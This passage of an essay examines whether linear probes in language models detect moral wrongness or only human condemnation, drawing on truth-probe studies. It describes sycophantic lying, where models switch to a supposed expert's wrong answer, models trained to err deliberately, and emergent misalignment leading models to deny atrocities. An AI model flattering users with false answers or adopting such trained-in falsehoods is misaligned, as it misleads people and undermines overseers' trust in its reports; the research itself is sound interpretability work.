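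Averages can still reveal an underlying quantity. Twenty-five thermometers with independent errors of about 0.2 degrees have an average error of only about 0.04 degrees. If moral verdicts work in the same way, m(x) is a good estimate of wrongness, and a better one the more groups it covers. We can write this as

c_g(x) = w(x) + b(x) + e_g(x)

where w is wrongness, b is a bias that all the groups share, and e_g is an error specific to group g. Averaging over more groups shrinks the contribution of e_g but leaves b untouched. Suppose that an action deserves a score of 0.9 but every group profits from it, which lowers condemnation by 0.6. The average settles near 0.3 however many groups we add.

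Shared biases are the main problem with equating m(x) with wrongness. If a whole society profits from a practice, or if the victims write little, the errors are all in the same direction. The rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 also look like two groups that agree and a third that has a different view, rather than three noisy measurements of one quantity, and their average of 0.6 describes none of the groups. The case for treating m(x) as an estimate of wrongness is therefore strongest where groups with different interests reach similar verdicts.

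### Predicting people's ratings

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several mid-sized models with people. Linear classifiers could recover moral foundations from the models' activations, most easily in the middle layers. The activations in these layers also predicted how wrong people judged actions to be. The similarities between moral categories in these layers most closely matched those in one brain region, the posterior cingulate cortex. The paper concludes that people and models share a computational basis for moral evaluation.

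Both readings predict this result. On the record reading, a model that represents condemnation should predict people's ratings because those ratings are condemnation. On the wrongness reading, a model that represents wrongness should predict them too, because wrongness causes them. The match with brain activity doesn't favor either reading, because the brain of someone making a moral judgment could be detecting wrongness or applying a fallible test.

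More accurate predictions would hardly help to tell a detector of wrongness from a detector of condemnation either. In the invented table of 1,000 actions, wrongness and condemnation differ in 50 cases and have a correlation of 0.90. A perfect detector of wrongness would therefore correlate with people's verdicts at 0.90, and a perfect detector of condemnation at 1.00. Ordinary error in a probe could easily hide that difference.

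Harm seems unusually easy to recover from a model's activations. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* tested how well activations predict people's detailed moral categorisations, and they predicted care and harm best, explaining about a third of the variation. Someone who thinks that wrongness consists largely in harm would expect this result. But it would also occur if people agreed more about harm than about the other categories, since consistent labels are easier to predict.

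### Universal concepts, short descriptions and reasons

Much of Gao's remaining hope is that some concepts are so widely useful that a model develops them for its own purposes, or can easily derive them from concepts it already has. With enough supervision, it might then be easier for a model to report whether something really is a tree than to simulate what people think. But Gao also expects the concepts of more capable models to diverge further from human ones.

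A model needs the concept of harm to predict who goes to hospital, who sues and who runs away, as well as who condemns whom. Accounts from a slave-holding society would mention escapes and revolts even if no writer objected to slavery, so a model could learn about the harm without relying on anyone's condemnation. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model represents only the record of what people condemn. It supports the claim that probes find what is wrong less directly, because surgery causes harm without being wrong, and because a probe trained on annotators' verdicts will weight harm as they do.

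Gao also discusses an argument by Collin Burns, a researcher who has looked for ways to identify truth inside models. Burns argues that it takes surprisingly little information to pick out what is true, as opposed to what people think is true. A list of correct answers to questions that people could not answer themselves might be enough to identify the direct translator. Gao's example of such a question is whether the Riemann hypothesis in number theory is true. If such a list is enough, its length sets an upper limit on the information needed. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so 20 answers could pick out one candidate from about a million.

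The moral counterpart would be a list of 20 actions on which wrongness and condemnation differ, with the correct verdicts. But Gao points out that a problem can be quick to state and still take an enormous amount of computation to solve, so training may not find the solution. The list would also be hard to obtain, because people who disagree about a moral question have no way to settle it comparable to a mathematical proof. Burns's argument gives a reason to think that a wrongness direction would be easy to specify if the model had one, but no reason to think that the model has one.

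A more promising reply appeals to people's reasons. Training text contains arguments as well as verdicts. People defend their judgments, object to each other's, admit inconsistencies and change their minds. To predict such text, a model has to represent which considerations count for or against an action and how people apply them to new cases. It might then extend familiar reasons to a practice that nobody has yet condemned, much as early opponents of slavery extended principles that its defenders already accepted. That would come close to representing what people would condemn if they knew more and reasoned better.

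Training rewards a model for predicting the arguments people find convincing, including some bad ones. Existing evidence is mixed. In reviewing earlier work, Yu and colleagues mention one finding that people rate models' moral justifications as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists, and another that models change their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

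A model that can reach an unpopular moral conclusion by reasoning may still not represent that conclusion in the activation that a probe is applied to. That activation comes at the end of one short sentence, before the model has written out any argument, so it may contain only the verdict that people usually give.

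## The case that models represent both and probes mix them

A model's activations could contain a general direction for how bad an action is and narrower directions for what particular groups condemn. Under the mixture reading, a moral probe blends these directions because they classify nearly all of the actions in its training set the same way.

To see how the blending happens, suppose an activation contains just two numbers, w and c. The first, w, is +1 for a wrong action and −1 for any other. The second, c, is +1 for an action that the annotators condemn and −1 for any other. If w and c agree on every training action, the average activation is (1, 1) for the actions labelled wrong and (−1, −1) for the rest, so the difference of means is (2, 2). A probe that uses this difference as its direction gives a score of 4 to an action that is wrong and condemned, and −4 to one that is neither.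 It gives a wrong action that the annotators accept a score of 2 − 2 = 0, halfway between the two.

The balance depends on how strongly the model encodes each number. If c is ±3 instead of ±1, the probe's weights become (2, 6). A wrong action that the annotators accept now scores 2 − 18 = −16, close to the −20 of an innocent action. So a probe that mixes both numbers can still behave almost exactly like a detector of condemnation.

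A probe still mixes wrongness (w) and condemnation (c) when its training data include cases where the two differ. The invented table of 1,000 actions has 50 such cases. If the model encodes w and c equally, the probe's weights are 1.8 for w and 2 for c. The weights shift slightly towards c because the labels record condemnation.

### Two points of view in one activation

Researchers have found models representing two points of view at once, though about facts rather than morals. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories in which something changes and a character may not notice. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model then processes a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". If Noor missed the swap, she believes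 this statement, but an observer who knows everything does not.

Zhu and colleagues fitted separate probes for the observer's and the character's points of view to the output of each attention head. Probes on many heads recovered the observer's answer. Probes for the character's answer did no better than chance on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. On some heads, a single probe recovered both answers at once.

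They then steered the model while it answered questions about what the characters believed. Without steering, it was right in 33% of the stories where the character had a false belief. Adding the direction for the character's belief made no real difference. Adding a direction for "true for the character but false for the observer" raised the figure to 66%, although accuracy fell from 95% to 85% in stories where the character's belief was true.

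*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes recovered the observer's answer easily in every model, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest. Accuracy on the character's belief generally rose with model size, to about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It fell after irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as adding random tokens, while accuracy on the observer's answer stayed high. The observer's answer may be easy to recover because the swap happens in both versions of the story, so a probe might only need to match the statement to the later state of the pitcher.

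Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, traced how a model chooses between the two answers. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions that controls the colour in the model's answer, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the cup. Separate components at the end of the question select whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Removing the component for beliefs from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 cut its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the one for reality cut its accuracy about the cup from 100% to 2%.

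The model can work out Anna's belief from what she saw, even when the text doesn't state it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) identified a mechanism for this, and the result ends up in the same set of directions. A component like this could also select the moral verdict that fits the current speaker.

But the comparison with morality is limited. These stories state what is in the pitcher and what colour the cup is, so the model can get the observer's answer from the text. Moral text has no comparable statement of what is wrong independently of anyone's judgment.

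### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The most detailed evidence that general and narrow directions coexist comes from truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each kind except the ethical one, which uses 4,000 short scenarios from ETHICS. Each ethical input to the probed model is a description of an action followed by the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The resulting probe therefore detects whether a moral verdict is correct rather than whether the action is wrong. The annotators' judgments determine which verdicts count as correct.

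Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they count a true statement as the lie because it breaks that instruction.

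They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. For the two sets of lies, honest answers take the place of true statements.

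The main results are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | Held-out items from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

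Probes also transferred well among the other kinds of truth, including ethical truth. The 0.28 is below chance because the expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, so the probe partly learned to rank false statements above true ones.

The last row matters most for the mixture reading because one direction works for both truth and sycophancy. Training on a single dataset failed to find that direction, so someone who tested only probes trained that way might have concluded that truth and sycophancy have nothing in common inside the model.

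That direction need not correspond to a single variable in the model. Suppose truth varies only along x in one dataset and only along y in another. A probe for either variable alone is at chance on the other dataset. A probe trained on both datasets learns x + y and succeeds on both, even if the model never adds the two variables. Ying and colleagues call a direction general if it classifies well across datasets, so x + y would qualify.

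How general and narrow directions relate also depends on the model's training. Probes fitted to the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the assistant version. Ying and colleagues suggest that assistant training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood.

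### Comparing the directions

If probes transfer well, we would expect their directions to be similar. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, predicted transfer only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56 (where 1 means perfect linear prediction). Ying and colleagues reached 0.98 with the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction. The formula discounts directions along which the activations barely vary, since these have little effect on the classification.

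For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes' outputs mostly agree.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the R² of 0.98. A probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe will do well to the extent that its scores correlate with that probe's scores. The cosine measures how closely two probes agree but doesn't explain why they agree.

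It also changes how we should interpret the average cosine of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found between probes for different moral foundations. Because that was an ordinary cosine, the probes might agree much more than it suggests, or less, depending on how moral text varies.

### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions both exist, Ying and colleagues used concept erasure, which removes from activations the information that lets a linear classifier predict a label. The simplest version subtracts an activation's component along a probe's direction. If that direction is v, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

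h′ = h − (h · v)v

For instance, erasing v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). One subtraction is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a new probe to the remaining vectors, subtracts its direction too, and repeats.

Ying and colleagues' version, Stratified INLP, separates general from specific directions in this order:

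1. Fit a probe to all the datasets together. Its direction is the first general direction.
2. Subtract that direction from every activation and fit another probe to all the datasets. Repeating this gives several general directions at right angles to one another.
3. With the general directions gone, do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove what only some of them share.
4. Fit probes to one dataset at a time, using what remains. Their directions are specific to that dataset.

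The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of items correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next four also did well. Most of the specific directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. So a probe trained on definitional statements can work almost perfectly on empirical ones, and vice versa, even though each kind of statement also has its own directions.

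In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which erases a label's linear information in one calculation while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one kind of truth and retrained the probes on the others. The new probes still worked on the kind of truth they were trained on, but they transferred well to some kinds and failed on others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six datasets, rather than all of them or just one.

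### From truth to condemnation

Extending these results to moral probes is an inference. Ying and colleagues did not test whether a model separates wrongness from condemnation, and they could not have done so with their ethical labels. They suggest only that the same pattern may hold for other concepts, such as sentiment, toxicity or intent.

If it does hold, transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose we test the probe with weights (2, 6), for which c is ±3, on a second society whose verdicts follow w exactly. The probe's score always has the same sign as c. If the original annotators agree with the second society on every test action, the probe is right every time, even though it relies mainly on the annotators' own verdicts. If they agree on only half, the probe is right half the time, even though w alone would classify every action correctly.

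So a probe may transfer poorly even if the model has a general direction, and a probe that transfers well may still include specific ones. Training a probe on data from several societies together would be more likely to find a general direction if there is one, but the probe might again be a sum of narrow directions, one for each society. Even a single general variable might represent average condemnation rather than wrongness.

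Work on moral text gives some direct evidence for a mixture of shared and narrow directions. Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes to dilemmas between two moral foundations. The directions for those two foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with about 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. Most of each dilemma direction was therefore specific either to that kind of conflict or to the wording of the examples, which could have affected the result because each probe had only 16 training pairs.

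The same work shows that the choice of comparison text can easily create a general direction. When each non-moral concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine between the concepts' probes was near zero. It rose to 0.53 when all the concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences, because every probe was then partly detecting a difference from that pool. A study of several cultures would have the same problem if it compared each culture's condemned actions with one common list of harmless actions.

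### Whether models use the general direction

A probe may be able to read a direction that has no effect on what the model does. Ying and colleagues tested for an effect by steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama model along truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, because both answers became more probable but the wrong one's log-probability rose more.

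This is a difficulty for the mixture reading. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also offer an explanation less damaging to the mixture reading: the questions tested factual knowledge, while the general direction also included information about sycophancy, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects were small, and none of the questions concerned morality.

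Other experiments have found general directions with large effects. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant to support or oppose 175 statements about values. One direction in its activations closely tracked its choices. Steering along this direction also changed its sentiment labels for headlines and its answers to factual questions. When steering pushed it towards a wrong answer, it often produced reasons supporting that answer, for instance that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

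That result counters the claim that general directions do nothing, but it also suggests that some of them may track both what the model treats as good and what it accepts as true. Lu and colleagues call theirs the valence-assent axis for this reason. A moral probe that picked up such a direction might detect only which statements the model is about to endorse.

Liga and colleagues found that models' moral judgments depend more on general evaluative mechanisms than on those specific to morality. In all 14 of their models, one direction shifted both moral and non-moral evaluations. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing the attention heads that serve both kinds of evaluation eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions, compared with 1–3% for heads chosen at random. Removing the direction that marks a case as moral weakened moral preferences by only 2–11% in seven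 of the eight models tested. The general mechanisms therefore affect moral verdicts, but they also respond to rudeness, recklessness and misfortune, so they are too broad to be a representation of wrongness.

A direction the model doesn't use could still be good enough if the aim is only to detect wrong actions. But if the general moral direction turned out to be a sum of narrow directions, one for what each group condemns, the mixture reading would reduce to the version of the record reading in which a model stores each group's verdicts. A probe's accuracy can't rule this out, because such a sum can classify actions just as well as a single variable that the model uses.

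## Whether truth probes can tell truth from common belief

Truth probes raise the same question as moral probes. Most statements that researchers can confidently label true are also widely believed, so a successful truth probe may have found either truth or common belief. Researchers have tested this more directly for truth than for morality, because they can often establish that a popular belief is false.

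### Statements that are both true and believed

In 2023 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two early kinds of truth probe and found that both failed on negated sentences, even when the training data included some. They also had a broader worry, which *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains: a probe may pick up any property that goes along with truth in its training data, such as how widely a statement is believed. Choosing the training statements more carefully doesn't remove this worry, because researchers need labels that nobody would dispute, and so the statements labeled true are also ones that most people believe.

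Marks and Tegmark used simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. They acknowledge that such statements can't separate truth from common belief, or from what educated people believe.

The experiments ruled out the simpler explanation that a truth probe measures how likely a sentence is to appear in text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated, while truth probes generally transferred well in the larger models.

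So a truth probe does more than measure how familiar a sentence is. But it could still measure how many people believe the sentence, since people who know that Paris is in France also believe that it is not in Australia.

### Searching for consistency instead of labels

If a probe learns people's mistakes from its labels, one remedy is to train it without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues developed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

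For each question, the researcher prepares two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher adjusts the activations so that the probe can't simply detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". The probe then gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training looks for weights that make this loss as small as possible, added up over all the questions:

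L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but uncertain, and its loss is 0.25. Giving 1 to one text and 0 to the other has a loss of 0, whichever text gets the 1. Labels are used only afterwards, to decide which end of the direction means "true".

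Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. Take any feature h that gives each question a value of 1 or 0. Their first theorem states that some probe has the lowest possible loss and gives exactly the answers in h. The proof constructs the probe:

1. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h for every question.
2. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
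3. Either h or 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.
4. The loss can't go below 0, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h.

The feature h could be whether a question has an even number of letters, or whether most people would answer yes. In a moral version of CCS, with pairs of texts that end in "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong", any group's verdicts would likewise have a loss of 0, provided that the group never calls the same act both wrong and not wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency alone can't identify truth. The property of being both true and widely believed passes the consistency test too, because every statement either has it or lacks it.

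The theorem shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A linear probe can only detect features that the model encodes along some direction, and its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that in practice the method finds the most prominent feature in the activations, and they tested this with film reviews.

Researchers gave reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert everyone agrees with, quoted a review, and added at random that Alice thought it was positive or negative. Each prompt had two versions, which ended with opposite verdicts on the review. CCS and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well when the prompts left Alice out, but when she was included, all three accurately predicted her opinion and failed to classify the reviews.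 When each prompt ended in a meaningless word, either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the final word of the text. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. In it, Alice classified short texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text being classified, so a probe could predict her answer only from her earlier behaviour. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the other two methods mostly gave the correct answers.

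The information about the reviews did not disappear when Alice gave her opinion. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Labels can therefore steer a probe toward the truth and away from one character's opinion if the two differ in the training data, but not away from common belief if that belief agrees with every label.

These results date from 2023 and concern early methods. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that whether probes fail on negated statements can depend on the layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, probes trained on plain statements about cities ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards in some early layers, but transferred well in the middle layers. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between factual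 tasks.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were reliable mainly when the model could recall a fact, and became weaker when it had to count or calculate. If moral directions behave similarly, a probe may work on familiar acts such as theft and fail on acts that take several steps of reasoning to judge. Judging the acts on which wrongness and condemnation differ may well take that kind of reasoning.

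### Models trained to make mistakes

Prompts like the ones about Alice only mention an opinion. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers themselves. They trained each of eight models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

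They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned either. In Bob's prompts the two come apart. To measure the result, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and correct ones each probe closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

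All scores are AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

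The results again depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer when the model gave Bob's, but some in later layers switched to Bob's answer. CCS probes rarely switched, even though they had failed with film reviews. However, they were less accurate overall and recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test.

This is good evidence against one version of the record reading as applied to facts. If an activation contained only the verdict of the speaker the model is imitating, a probe could not have recovered correct answers from Bob's prompts. But we can learn much less from the experiment about common belief, because for most of the questions, such as whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, the correct answer is also the one most informed people would give.

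Arithmetic is a partial exception. Hardly anyone has expressed an opinion about 4,817 + 2,966, so a model can't have stored what people believe about it. In the harder test, the best method recovered between 49% and 88% of the gap on the five kinds of arithmetic problem. A defender of the record reading could reply that the model represents what people would say if they worked out the sum. In arithmetic that is the correct answer, but it is an open question whether people who worked out a new moral case would reach the right verdict.

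Bob's errors are also unlike popular misconceptions. Most follow an artificial rule the model learned in a short period of extra training, whereas popular misconceptions appear throughout the model's original training text. The questions about capitals come closest to an ordinary human error, because Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. But the models barely learned to make this mistake, and the floor and ceiling (0.89 and 0.93) were too close for Mallen and colleagues to reliably measure how much of the gap the probes had closed.

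### The beliefs of earlier centuries

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used errors that many people really believed. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five typical members of an era, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. One statement Darwin would have believed is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

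Both kinds of statement are false, so a probe that tracks truth should give both low scores. A probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs should give the believed ones higher scores when the model plays Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and ran their main tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

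With no persona, the probe gave an average score of 0.41 to true statements that people of the time accepted. It gave −1.10 to falsehoods the personas would have believed and −0.97 to those they would have rejected. So belief in an earlier era did not raise a statement's score.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. The model evidently represents what people of an era would have believed separately from what is true. That fits the idea that a model represents both, but here the truth probe did not mix them.

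The right angle calls for some caution because the separate probe may partly detect the kind of claim or the style of writing. The believed statements include abandoned scientific theories, while the rejected ones include invented historical events. An ordinary cosine can also understate how much two probes agree. The average scores are better evidence because they don't depend on comparing directions.

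The researchers then made the models adopt the personas, using methods of increasing depth. The lightest was a prompt describing the persona. Another was a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 300 answers in the persona's voice. The deepest, Open Character Training, trains a model on a written description of the persona's worldview and on the persona's reflections about itself.

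For comparison, they examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it behave badly in many other situations. Their main examples were models trained on bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores of false statements moved, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

| Training | False statements scored | Shift, Llama 70B | Shift, Qwen 8B | Llama defended the claim |
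|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the persona's answers | Beliefs of the era | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | Beliefs of the era | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities or praise for their perpetrators | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% |

The shifts for Open Character Training are measured relative to the matched statements the persona would have rejected. For the last column, the experimenters had the model assert a false claim and then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The 56% covers all 13 categories of statement in the misalignment test.

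Judges recognised the persona in 98% of the fine-tuned model's answers to questions about identity. But when challenged, the model usually withdrew the persona's false claims, often while staying in character. It defended claims with higher probe scores more often, from about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below the mean to about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

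Role-play did affect the activations. A persona prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but it lowered the scores for the persona's own false beliefs least, as one would expect if the model were partly tracking the persona's view. At one layer of the Llama model, the scores for these beliefs fell by 0.91 on the probe's raw scale, while those for the matched statements fell by 1.88. But much of the effect did not depend on the particular persona. At the same layer, 32 biographical facts about the right persona produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of statement, and facts about other personas produced a gap of 0.67.

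In the Llama model, Open Character Training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

The larger shift under emergent misalignment was measured on different statements, so it isn't directly comparable with the shift under role-play. The two categories that moved most were also denying atrocities and praising their perpetrators. In the Llama model, ordinary factual falsehoods moved by only 0.01, and statements such as "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable" by only 0.05. Still, the amount of training doesn't explain the difference between misalignment and role-play. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama models on about 7,000 examples of either kind, misalignment training moved its statements by 0.44, and training on Ada Lovelace's persona moved hers by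 0.17.

Misalignment also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, the new direction had a cosine of 0.58 with the original, compared with about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. The shift in scores could have been an artefact of this rotation, so Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the misaligned model with the original probe. With that probe, the shift for denials of atrocities was larger, at 0.48 instead of 0.29. Training can therefore change which statements a model represents as true, even though asking it to play someone who believes them has little effect.

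This evidence separates truth from the beliefs of an imitated speaker and from the common beliefs of the past, but not from what people believe now. The instructions for writing the statements specified claims that are false "by modern scientific/historical consensus", so a probe that tracked modern consensus would also give Darwin's errors low scores.

### Truth according to the surrounding text

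A truth probe's output also depends on what comes before the statement. Schouten and colleagues placed premises before a statement and measured how much the output changed. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the Northern Hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. They trained some probes on texts without premises and tested them on texts with premises.

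One truth probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave statements an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. Supporting premises raised it to 0.78 and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24, which is how a judgment of truth should respond to evidence. But unrelated premises changed the output about 90% as much as relevant ones did, and premises replaced with random characters changed it slightly more than relevant ones did. Training the probes on texts with premises reduced these errors to between 50% and 60% of the effect of a relevant premise.

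The direction also has some effect on how the model combines statements. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of true premises toward "false", the probe's output for a statement that followed from them dropped by up to about ten percentage points. So the probes detect something the model uses, but it is closer to "true given this text" than to "true".

A moral probe's output may change after a persona prompt because the model is representing the persona's verdict, or because the probe is reacting to the extra text. Testing an irrelevant prompt of similar length would help distinguish these explanations. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about specific people so that their probes would not pick up a character's beliefs, but they acknowledge that it is hard to separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones.

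### Why moral labels are different

To separate truth from common belief, researchers need false statements that many people now believe. They can find such statements about matters of fact. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, targets common misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. The correct answers to such questions don't depend on what people believe. Many people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but it is too narrow for the human eye to see from that distance.

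Farquhar and colleagues tried label-free probes on these questions. The probes on Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for literal answers that avoided common myths. This mainly shows how sensitive the methods are to wording. Poor accuracy alone would not show that a probe tracks common belief, because a probe that did so should give high scores to popular misconceptions and low scores to their corrections.

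A moral version of TruthfulQA is much harder to build. The beliefs that light travels through an aether and that keeping slaves is acceptable were both once common, and almost everyone who considers them today rejects them. Physicists gave up the aether partly because experiments failed to detect it, and the results of those experiments did not depend on what anyone hoped. There was no comparable measurement for slavery. A researcher who labels it wrong relies on a moral judgment that nearly everyone now shares, so a probe's high score for slave-keeping could reflect either its wrongness or the present consensus.

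In the misalignment experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model write pairs of "true" and "false" statements, and defined the true one as "the factually correct / morally aligned / good stance". Facts are enough to label a statement about the Moon landing, but labeling the claim that torturing animals for entertainment is wrong requires a judgment about which stance is good. Although most readers will agree with both labels, only the Moon landing label could help to show that a probe tracks something other than agreement.

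The contrast between the aether and slavery is not absolute. Most people, including most researchers who label data, accept on authority that there is no aether, and a moral naturalist could add that slavery's effects on human needs are also measurable. But a slaveholder could have accepted those measurements and still denied that they settled the moral question. In the aether dispute, both sides had already agreed to accept the kind of evidence that the measurements provided.

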